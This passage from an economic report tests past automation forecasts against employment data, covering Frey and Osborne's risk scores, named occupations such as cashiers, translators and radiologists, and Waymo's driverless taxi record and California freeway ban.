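| Frey and Osborne, United States, 2013–2018 | 7.4% | 10.9% |

(The first row compares the riskier half of 38 broad occupations with the safer half, and counts each occupation equally however many people work in it.)

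According to the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), total employment rose in all 21 countries, with increases ranging from 3.3 percent in Finland to 23.5 percent in Ireland. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth. They did tend to have faster productivity growth, as you would expect if the scores had identified real room for automation. This is weak evidence, though, because some of these countries, such as Slovakia and Poland, were also catching up with richer ones.

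Within countries, the gap of 12 percentage points is large. If the two halves had started out the same size, the riskier half would have shrunk from 50 to about 47 percent of jobs in seven years. Jobs also became less stable in the riskier occupations, where workers' average time in their job, adjusted for age, fell by about a month over the period for every 10 extra points of risk. Workers with little education were concentrated in these occupations, and even more so by 2019. Their employment rate still kept up with everyone else's, mostly because their number had fallen.

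The American results are less favourable to the scores. The difference of 3.5 points between 2013 and 2018 could be chance. Coelli and Borland got a clearer result when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the cut-off. Growth over the five years was 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at a probability of 0. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but the probabilities explain only about 2 percent of the variation in growth between occupations.

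They then tested whether the scores predicted employment growth better than the method economists already had, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. Employment in routine cognitive jobs, mostly office and sales work, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once they controlled for these groups, Frey and Osborne's probabilities had no clear relationship with employment growth. About 81 percent of the routine cognitive jobs were in the high-risk category, so most of what the scores got right was that office work would grow slowly, which the older method had already identified. The result weakens Frey and Osborne's case for their method, which they had proposed because they thought the routine classification was no longer adequate.

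Frey and Osborne scored the jobs that existed in 2010, so figures from that year are a useful check on the popular version of the claim. If machines had been removing the high-risk jobs at a steady pace until 2030, 40 percent of them would have gone by 2018. Instead, the number of high-risk jobs had grown by 12 percent. Automation need not be steady, and the recovery from the recession raised employment in nearly every occupation, but that recovery would have had to be extraordinarily strong to offset losses on that scale.

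The growth rates in the table imply that the high-risk share of US jobs fell slightly, from 48.3 percent in 2013 to about 47.5 percent in 2018. At that pace it would fall by about 3 points in 20 years, which is in line with Handel, who expects a fall of 2 to 4 points between 2010 and 2030. He also found that the BLS employment projections, which assume gradual change, predicted changes in the sizes of the risk groups over eight years better than the scores did.

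Other tests show the same weak pattern. ITIF compared the scores with employment from 2013 to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between a higher score and slower growth, which means the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in growth (0.26 squared). ITIF regards this as a failure, and for a forecast of mass job loss it certainly is, but occupations with higher scores did tend to grow more slowly, as Frey and Osborne would have expected.

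Islam and Shaon (2020), in *If the Prospect of Some Occupations Are Stagnating with Technological Advancement?*, made their own list of vulnerable occupations from 45 O*NET measures and found that employment in them had grown half as fast as in the rest over four years. They treated finger dexterity as a sign of routine work that machines can do, whereas Frey and Osborne treated it as an obstacle to automation. Both methods can pick out slow-growing jobs despite this basic disagreement, so slow growth is weak evidence for the reasoning behind either.

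It is also unclear how much of the slower growth came from robots and machine learning. Handel's article for BLS lists older causes that were still affecting the same occupations, including ordinary office software, online shopping, self-service and offshoring. None of these depends on the technology Frey and Osborne wrote about.

### The reappraisal after generative AI

In 2018 Osborne and Frey defended the size of their estimate by citing the fall in farm jobs since 1900. They argued that someone making the same assessment in 1900 might have reached a similar number. The comparison shows that the figure is not absurd, but the change in farming took most of a century. They also compared themselves with the computer scientist Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that computers would take over routine work and was careful not to say when. Simon was a risky example, because Handel's list of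 overoptimistic AI forecasts includes his prediction, made the same year, that machines would be able to do any human work by the 1980s.

Five years later, Frey and Osborne (2023) reconsidered their conclusions in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They expected generative AI to disrupt some work but not to cause widespread automation. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey thought the bottlenecks they had identified in 2013 would continue to limit automation for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs". He and Osborne thought that AI made too many mistakes to be trusted with important decisions, and that companies would use it for lower-stakes work such as customer service, or in warehouses, where engineers can simplify the environment.

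Their argument about creativity had changed little. In 2013 they had written that a computer can produce something new fairly easily, and that the hard part is stating what people value clearly enough to program it. In 2023 they wrote that AI does best when people know what to optimise, such as the score in a video game, and asked what one would optimise to get something entirely new. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

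The condition about major breakthroughs has turned out to be important, because AI agents now write software and analyse data, which is much of the work in the science and engineering occupations that Frey and Osborne put at low risk. In 2013 they also found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer. Soto and colleagues' grouping of industries, which places finance and professional services among the most exposed to AI, suggests nearly the reverse.

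Employment data cannot show that Frey and Osborne were wrong about what machines could technically do, since a job can survive for years after a machine could have taken it. But governments and journalists used the scores to predict which jobs would shrink, by how much and when. For the 2010s, the scores were modestly useful for predicting which jobs would grow more slowly, though the older distinction between routine and other work provided nearly all of the same information. They did not show how many jobs would be lost, and the rough timeline was wrong for at least the first eight years.

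## Occupations named as next to go: what happened to them

Frey and Osborne gave almost every occupation a score, but most writers on automation made their case with examples, such as truck drivers, translators, cashiers and radiologists. In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel checked what had happened to employment in the jobs they named. He took the jobs from four widely cited works: Frey and Osborne's paper, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) and *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm.

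The list had 27 occupations, excluding radiologists, whom BLS did not count separately at the time. The 27 held 31.2 million jobs in 2008, about a fifth of the US total. Handel divided them by whether earlier computers had already been changing the work. In ten of them, including truck drivers, cleaners, fast-food workers, surgeons and translators, computers mostly had not, so a fall in employment would suggest that the new robots and AI were the cause. The other 17, including cashiers, programmers, telemarketers, journalists and lawyers, had been affected for years by office software, the internet or offshoring, any of which could explain a fall. The division is rough; for example, financial advisers are among the ten, although automated advice services date from the early 2000s.

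For 2008 to 2018, Handel used the files behind BLS's ten-year employment projections, which include the self-employed and let him compare actual growth with what BLS had expected. For 1999 to 2009, he used a BLS survey that leaves out the self-employed, so the two series are not directly comparable. The number of housekeepers appears to fall from 1.5 million in 2008 to 0.9 million in 2009, but only because the 2009 figure excludes the many who are self-employed.

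### Growth from 2008 to 2018

| | Growth BLS projected | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| Ten occupations exposed mainly to new robots and AI | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| Seventeen occupations already affected by older computing | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Interpreters and translators | 22.2% | 49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
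| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |

Employment in the ten occupations that new machines were supposed to be replacing grew by 13.9 percent, twice as fast as employment as a whole. Fast-food workers and freight and warehouse labourers accounted for 86 percent of the increase. The other eight occupations together grew by only 3.4 percent, about half the average. That is far from a collapse, but the figure for the whole group overstates how well most of them did.

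Fast food is the clearest example of a failed forecast. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour and pay for itself within a year, and some commentators thought fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 percent by about 2030. Fast-food employment grew by nearly 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. The number of housekeepers fell by 0.3 percent over the same decade, although robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002.

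Without customer service, total employment in the 17 occupations with a longer history of computing would have fallen by 1.5 percent. Handel's table shows that employment fell in nine of the 16 occupations he could follow, although he writes eleven in the text. The declines often had older and more ordinary causes than AI. BLS researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketing to "do not call" registers and caller ID, and journalists had been losing work to the internet since before 2009.

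### Changes in job titles

Some of the largest changes are partly due to jobs being classified under different titles. The number of computer programmers fell by 176,000, but the number of people the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) classed as application software engineers rose by 429,000. Programmers and the two categories of software engineer together held 1.34 million jobs in 2008 and 1.62 million in 2018, a rise of 21 percent. In its notes on the 2024–34 projections, BLS expects the programmer category to keep shrinking because software is automating some of the work and people with other computer job titles are doing more of it. Handel adds offshoring, which BLS had earlier considered the main cause. The 41 percent fall in programmers therefore includes jobs lost to automation, jobs that moved abroad and jobs that continued under another title.

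The number of surgeons fell by 30 percent in the same data, from 54,500 to 38,200. Handel doubts that surgical robots were responsible. The occupational codes also changed between the two years, so some surgeons may now be counted in another category.

The number of jobs lost depends as much on an occupation's size as on its rate of decline. Half of all US occupations have fewer than about 54,000 jobs, so a writer can name many that are disappearing even if total employment barely changes.

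To see how common steep declines were, Handel followed 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. He looked for those that shrank by at least 25 percent per decade, because an occupation that does so for two decades keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent, of its jobs. The 44 percent loss is close to the 47 percent of the popular forecast. About 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held only 9 percent of jobs in 1999. (The match with Arntz and colleagues' 9 percent of jobs at risk is a coincidence.)

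Many of the jobs in those occupations survived. Handel's strictest count covers 81 occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the whole period. Together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of the 1999 total, while total employment rose by 19.5 million. The largest losses were among data-entry workers, telemarketers, programmers, sewing machine operators and typists. Most of these occupations shrank because of the personal computer, foreign trade or machinery that long predates machine learning.

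### Counts since 2019

The four works that Handel used were published between 2013 and 2017, and most of the decade he studied was over by the time they appeared. He also cited Bureau of Labor Statistics projections to 2029, which show only modest changes, but these can't test a forecast of rapid change. The agency's *Employment Projections* (2026) states that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

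Newer counts are a better test, and they include the first years of generative AI. The table compares Handel's figures with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, published in August 2026. The count of translators is from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*, and the 2024 count of paralegals is from the Bureau's previous projections.

| | Jobs in 2019 | Projected for 2029 | Latest count | Change since 2019 |
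|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 162.8 million | 168.8 million | 170.3 million | +5% |
| Cashiers | 3,601,000 | 3,336,000 | 3,106,000 | −14% |
| Customer service representatives | 3,019,000 | 2,960,000 | 2,666,000 | −12% |
| Retail salespersons | 4,371,000 | 4,346,000 | 3,998,000 | −9% |
| Interpreters and translators | 77,400 | 92,900 | 73,900 | −5% |
| Supervisors of retail sales staff | 1,476,000 | 1,395,000 | 1,420,000 | −4% |
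| Paralegals and legal assistants | 337,800 | 373,100 | 376,200 | +11% |

By 2025, employment of cashiers, customer service representatives, retail salespersons and translators had fallen below the levels projected for 2029, even though total employment had already passed its 2029 projection. Handel argued in 2022 that past results gave no reason to think the projections systematically underestimated job losses, but they did underestimate losses in these four occupations. The table overrepresents declining occupations because most of its entries come from the BLS list of occupations expected to lose the most jobs. Several writers expected paralegals to lose work as software became able to search legal documents, but by 2024 there were already more paralegals than projected for 2029.

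Still, combined employment of cashiers and customer service representatives fell by about 850,000 in six years. The forecasters had named both occupations, and neither decline was visible in 2018, so it matters whether the technology they had in mind was the cause.

### Cashiers and Amazon's checkout-free shops

Cashiers' work mostly was not automated. The best-known attempt to replace them with AI was Amazon Go, a chain of small shops where customers took what they wanted and left. A system called Just Walk Out used cameras and sensors to record what each person picked up, then charged their account. Amazon opened the first shop in Seattle in 2016. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering opening as many as 3,000 by 2021, with about 50 in major cities by the end of 2019. Amazon would not comment, according to Supermarket News' *Up to 3,000 Amazon Go stores may be on the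 way* (2018).

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go stores. Fortune (2026) reported that only 15 were left and that 57 larger Amazon Fresh supermarkets were closing too. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". Wahba (2026), in *Amazon is closing its futuristic Go and Fresh stores*, concluded that good technology and logistics are not enough to run a shop well.

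Amazon's cashier-free technology worked, at least in small spaces. Amazon put it in most of the 63 Fresh stores it opened in the United States and Britain between September 2020 and September 2022, and later removed it from the larger ones. The newsletter *The Batch* noted in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* that the system needs high ceilings, which existing shops may not have. It seems to suit places where people buy a few things in a hurry. According to an Associated Press report in The Republic, more than 360 locations belonging to other companies in five countries use it, as do more than 40 break rooms in Amazon's North American warehouses.

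Even the 3,000 shops would have made little difference to employment. If each had employed ten fewer cashiers, 30,000 jobs would have been lost, less than 1 percent of US cashier jobs in 2019. The number of cashiers fell by 495,000 between 2019 and 2025.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* projects that cashier jobs will fall a further 6 percent by 2035, mainly because of self-service checkouts and online shopping. Self-service checkouts need no machine learning, and they save the shop labour partly because customers do the work themselves. This fits Syverson's finding that productivity accelerated a lot in retail although few retailers use AI. The forecasters who named cashiers were right that the job would shrink, but shops cut these jobs with equipment that already existed when the forecasts were made.

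A decline of this size doesn't have to involve many layoffs. BLS expects employers to have about 521,000 cashier openings a year until 2035, all to replace people who retire or leave for other work. It projects a loss of only 20,000 cashier jobs a year, which employers could achieve by leaving about one vacancy in 27 unfilled. This would hurt the people who would have taken those jobs, and they don't appear in any count of workers who lost theirs.

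### Customer service

The case that AI is now taking jobs is stronger in customer service. Companies had been trying to automate the work for decades, first with recorded menus and then with speech recognition, and had moved many of the jobs abroad. Employment still grew by a third between 2008 and 2018. It reached 3.02 million in 2019, then fell to 2.81 million in 2024 and 2.67 million in 2025.

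The last of these falls was almost as large as the one the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had expected over a decade. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS expected the occupation to lose 154,000 jobs, but the next set of figures showed a loss of 148,000 in one year. BLS now projects a further loss of 142,000 over the ten years to 2035, starting from the lower number.

A single year's change in these counts may be partly noise. BLS also expected AI to reduce the number of insurance claims adjusters from 356,000 in 2024 to 338,000 in 2034, but the count rose to 376,000 in 2025. Some of the one-year fall in customer service may be noise too, but the fall of 353,000 since 2019 is too large to explain that way.

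The figures cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* attributes the decline to self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, which let customers do simple things without talking to anyone, and the Bureau expects these systems to take over more tasks gradually. An airline app that lets passengers change seats reduces phone calls whether or not it uses AI. Employment had also started to fall before most companies could have used language models for this work, dropping by about 205,000 between 2019 and 2024. The fall in 2025 fits Frey and Osborne's 2023 expectation that companies would use generative AI for customer service, but that is only one year of data.

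### Translators

Machine translation was among the most impressive achievements of AI in the 2010s, yet the number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose by half between 2008 and 2018, more than twice as fast as BLS had projected. Businesses needed more translation as they traded across more borders. Cheaper translation may also have led them to translate material they would not have translated before, a scale effect, but the data do not show how much this contributed.

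Growth has since stopped. Slator, which covers the language industry, reported a BLS estimate of 78,300 jobs in 2023. The count fell to 75,300 in 2024 and 73,900 in 2025, a drop of 5.6 percent in two years. Officially projected job growth has also fallen, from 20 percent over 2019–29 to 2 percent over 2025–35.

The losses seem to be concentrated among freelancers. In 2023, 32 percent of interpreters and translators were self-employed, or about 25,000 people. By 2025 the share was 28 percent, or about 21,000. The number with an employer hardly changed, so the drop in self-employment accounts for nearly all of the losses. Rounding in the percentages could shift these figures by several hundred, but not by enough to alter the pattern.

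AI would probably affect document translation first. A company that buys translations by the document can stop buying them, or pay less for someone to correct a machine's draft, without dismissing anybody. Interpreters who work for hospitals, schools and courts are harder to replace, and most US states require court interpreters to hold a certificate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts interpreters and translators together, so a rise in one group could make a fall in the other look smaller than it is. BLS expects demand for sign-language interpreters to grow as deaf people make more use of video relay services, in which an interpreter joins a call.

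BLS also expects people to keep most translation jobs because computers cannot yet match a human translator in most cases. Its projection depends heavily on that judgement, which is the one most likely to become outdated. The job counts also don't show when a freelancer still works but earns half as much, and in this occupation that may be more common than losing work entirely.

### Radiologists

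The most famous forecast about a single occupation came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. He advised that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton thought it obvious that software would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

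A paper published the same year in a leading radiology journal, quoted by Handel, also warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". In 2024, a doctor recalled in The New Republic being in the third year of college when Hinton spoke. The doctor was by then in the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school, for a job that Hinton had expected to be obsolete.

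The forecast's ten years ended in November 2026, and radiologists are in short supply. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 and that demand is growing fast. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites data from the job site Indeed showing more radiology jobs listed in 2025 than five years earlier. Pay and openings are better evidence than the number of radiologists, because hospitals can hire only as many as the training system has produced. If software had been replacing radiologists, their pay should have come under pressure even while their numbers held up.

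The number of radiologists also rose, but slowly. American Medical Association records used by Handel show 36,493 radiologists treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all doctors treating patients fell from 4.35 to 4.26 percent, continuing a decline that began before Hinton spoke. CNN reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 5 percent growth from 2024 to 2034, above the average for all occupations. The BLS's own table shows 2.7 percent growth, from 28,200 jobs to 29,000, slightly below the average of 3.1 percent. The BLS counts fewer radiologists than the medical association does, so the two series cannot be combined. An American College of Radiology study projected steady growth until 2055, according to a May 2025 New York Times report by Steve Lohr, quoted in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025).

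Hinton was more accurate about the software. According to Handel, many papers had found by 2022 that AI could match or beat radiologists at interpreting particular kinds of image. Radiologists have since added AI to computer-aided diagnosis, software that helps them find abnormalities in scans, and BLS expects this to make them more efficient. It still projects that their employment will grow because an ageing population needs more scans.

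Hinton's mistake was partly to treat reading images as the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors on which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with them and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Suppose, for illustration, that reading takes 40 percent of a radiologist's time, the rest of the work grows in line with the number of scans, and AI halves reading time. Each scan then takes 20 percent less of the radiologist's time, so a 25 percent increase in scans is enough to keep everyone busy. If reading were the entire job, the number of scans would have to double.

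Hinton has accepted much of this. In a New York Times interview, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he said he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed, though not about the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. In *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith observes that perhaps nobody is more confident that AI will eliminate jobs than the engineers who build it. Hinton knew how fast image recognition was improving, which gave him good grounds for predicting what software would be able to detect in scans but very little information about how a hospital divides up its work.

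If medical schools and hospitals had taken the advice, the United States would have run short of radiologists. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so those already in training in 2016 would have kept up the supply until about 2021. If a career lasts 35 years, nearly 3 percent of radiologists retire each year, so five years without replacements would have left the country with about a seventh fewer of them in 2026, when hospitals were already paying more than half a million dollars a year to hire one.

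## Self-driving cars and trucks

Radiologists do much besides reading scans, but taxi and truck drivers mostly drive, so it seemed that machines could take over their entire job. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace most transport workers in a first wave of automation, and company leaders went further by giving dates.

### The dated forecasts

On 25 September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the signing of a California law that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person at the wheel. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), he said "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. He wanted a broad group of Google employees to test the cars within a year and expected the public to get them several years later. He also predicted that day that self-driving cars would be commercially available within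 a decade.

In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, as Durbin (2016) reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*. Ride-hailing services would use it first, and sales to the public would follow. According to The Machinist, a trade magazine, Ford planned a "high-volume" Level 4 vehicle that would be in commercial operation in 2021.

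SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels of driving automation. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but the driver has to stay alert and ready to take over. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, for example in particular cities. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions without human input, but none exists yet.

| Forecast | Target year | What had happened by then |
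|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | No public driverless service |
| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars commercially available | 2022 | Driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| Ford, 2016: driverless ride-hailing cars in high volume | 2021 | Ford had no such service |

Lyft in 2016 and Elon Musk of Tesla in 2019 also gave dates for driverless taxi fleets, and missed them.

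Google's project, which began in 2009, became Waymo, which Google's parent, Alphabet, now owns. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Brin's shorter forecast was about three years too early, and his longer one came true on a small scale. Ford got the date and the volume wrong, but it was right that ride-hailing passengers would get the technology before private buyers. The BlueCruise system in the cars Ford sells today is Level 2.

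### Why the cars were late

In 2012 Brin said that Google's software needed a person to take over in construction zones. In 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. These zones are hard for software partly because no two are alike. Cones can change the layout of a road overnight, and a worker or police officer may be directing traffic by hand.

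If a self-driving car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles, a commuter who drives 1,000 miles a month would have to take over about once a year and might think the car nearly finished. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At the same failure rate, they would have met 3,330 such situations, or 36 a day, with nobody at the wheel. A car that impresses people in a demonstration can still be far from working without a driver, which is probably the main reason the forecasts were too early.

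Even a company that has solved the problem then has to show that it has, which takes a lot of driving. If crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, then

**probability of no crash in *n* miles = e^(−*rn*)**

If cars crash at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that they drive *n* miles without a crash is about e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5 percent once *rn* is greater than 3. IIHS's figures imply that human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. A company whose cars had never crashed would need to drive 750,000 miles to be 95 percent confident that they crashed less often than people. For a kind of crash that is a hundred times rarer, it would need 75 million miles, and any crashes along the way would increase the distance. Waymo drove only about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, so for most of the past decade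 no company could have proved from its record that its cars caused fewer of the worst crashes than human drivers did.

In 2012 Google's cars were covering about 50,000 miles between safety interventions by a human driver, which Brin called "not good enough". Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reportable crash about once every 250,000 miles. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because not every intervention prevents a crash, but Brin was right to be cautious.

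Driverless vehicles also carry expensive sensors, which IIHS notes can be damaged in minor bumps. Waymo has to pay for its cars too, whereas most ride-hailing drivers bring their own. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that loss came from other businesses in the division, and Alphabet does not publish Waymo's share. The division lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so growth has not yet reduced its losses.

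Rules vary by place, and sometimes between regulators in the same state. In California the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether Waymo's cars may drive without anyone at the wheel, and the Public Utilities Commission decides where they may carry passengers. In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand from five counties to 18, but in November the department banned its cars from every freeway in the state. Driverless trucks were carrying freight in Texas in 2025. California only recently wrote rules for testing heavy driverless trucks, and the truck company Kodiak still has a safety driver in its trials there.

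### People who help the cars

Driverless cars still depend on people. Waymo has remote staff who can help a car that gets stuck. In California they did so 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides, as Hubbard (2026) calculated from state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argued in a Fortune interview that calling the cars "highly automated" would be more honest than calling them autonomous (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

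This remote help takes far less labour than driving. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California that quarter, or about 44,000 a day. If a human driver can manage two rides an hour for eight hours, those rides would take about 2,800 shifts a day. The remote staff handled about 1,760 stops a day, which would take 18 shifts at five minutes each or 110 at half an hour each. Waymo needs more people than this, because someone has to be free when a car calls and others have to clean, charge and repair the fleet. Reimer's point is useful for understanding the cars, but it gives little reason to think they save no labour.

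The number of remote stops grew with the distance driven, not with the number of rides. It stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles from the second quarter to the third, while the cars drove 18 percent more miles and gave 3 percent fewer rides. Many of the extra miles were driven without a rider, which raised the empty share of mileage from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Waymo therefore drove about 8.2 miles for an average ride of 4.25 miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or that a pause in freeway service had spread the cars inefficiently. His data cannot separate these explanations. Taxis with human drivers also cruise empty, but an owner who pays no driver has less reason to limit empty miles.

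### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week in 15 US cities. That is roughly a quarter more than in February, when it reported more than 400,000. Its annual rides had more than tripled to 15 million in 2025. In February it was operating in six metropolitan areas and planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By late October it was well short of that plan and had not yet launched in London or Tokyo. Waymo's own forecasts for less than a year ahead are running late too, though by months instead of years.

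Waymo's fleet is small for such a well-publicized service. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that two recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At half a million rides a week, each car gives about 16 rides a day.

#### The safety record

The best independent evidence on safety comes from IIHS, whose researchers had to adjust for differences in crash reporting to compare self-driving cars fairly with human drivers. Companies testing self-driving cars have had to report even trivial incidents, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that did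 not count. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

Waymo was the only company that published its mileage, so its crash rate was the only one that could be calculated. Its cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68 percent lower than the rate for human drivers, who covered 222 billion miles in the same places and years.

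| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (few miles) |

With 64 crashes, chance alone could move the overall figure to anywhere between about 60 and 76 percent, so there is little doubt about the direction. Judging which crashes a person would have reported adds some uncertainty that is harder to measure. Waymo's cars were also involved in 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The study's abstract, in *Rise of the machines*, adds that they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than people do, and that other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often. The second result is reassuring because a cautious car that brakes unexpectedly could have been rear-ended more often.

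Waymo's own figures, over more than 270 million miles to June 2026, are almost the same, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Reimer cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from several years ago are weaker evidence about today's cars. The two studies agree despite covering mostly different miles, which partly addresses this concern. In California, collisions of all kinds, including minor ones, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters in the current data.

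IIHS is more worried about other companies, which have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their vehicles crash per mile. Reading every crash report by hand will also not keep up as fleets grow.

#### Freeways and recalls

Self-driving cars can have a low average crash rate and still behave dangerously in unusual situations. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It stopped them nationwide in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

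California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson called its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides the same day in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing with specialists at the wheel.

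The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo has no permanent remedy yet and is keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for that problem on 6 November, before filing the recall.

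NHTSA is examining whether a software update late last year failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations it is examining happened after the update. NHTSA and the federal crash investigation board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

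All of this is compatible with the crash statistics, because a driverless fleet can avoid the ordinary mistakes of tired, drunk and distracted people and still repeat one unusual mistake across thousands of cars. When Waymo's software enters a closed lane, the state takes every Waymo off the freeway, whereas the police would deal with a human driver individually.

The freeway ban also matters for Waymo's business. Its weekly rides in California fell from an average of 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, when freeway service was off or only starting to return. They rose to 357,000 in September, Waymo's busiest month there so far. School holidays and other seasonal factors could explain some of the swing, but if the summer pattern repeats, Waymo's California rides will fall again this winter.

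### How many driving jobs were at risk

The White House, Goldman Sachs and the Center for Global Policy Solutions, a Washington think tank, published estimates in 2016 and 2017 of how self-driving vehicles could affect driving jobs. The size of these estimates depends mainly on which drivers they include. Handel found, in an article for BLS, that some writers had counted three million truck-driving jobs as vulnerable, using a broad category that also covers people who deliver parcels in light vans or sell goods along a delivery route. Only 1.7 million of those jobs were in heavy and tractor-trailer trucks.

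Some heavy-truck drivers, such as the cement-truck drivers Handel mentions, work locally rather than on the long highway routes that suit self-driving trucks best. Besides local work, the economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco and the sociologist Steve Viscelli also subtracted tasks other than driving and loads that need special handling. The long-haul jobs that remained were a small part of the usual count.

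Besides driving on the highway, truck drivers check the truck, secure the load, deal with paperwork and customers, and manoeuvre in crowded yards. Suppose a long-haul driver spends 70 percent of working time on the highway and the rest on these other tasks. If a machine takes over the highway driving, the work of 100 drivers shrinks to 30 jobs, all of them local, near the depots where the highway trips begin and end. An estimate that counts only whole jobs would put the loss at zero if it required the machine to do every task, and at 100 if it didn't.

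Cheaper freight would bring some of the work back through the scale effect. If companies shipped twice as much by road, the local work would need 60 drivers. Demand for freight probably doesn't respond that strongly, because transport is only a small part of the price of most goods. So long-haul drivers are still exposed to this technology, though the better estimates put fewer jobs at risk.

### Driverless trucks

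*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry in the early 2020s as a "graveyard of failed startups". Highway freight had looked easy to automate because a truck follows a known route, mostly on roads without pedestrians or traffic lights.

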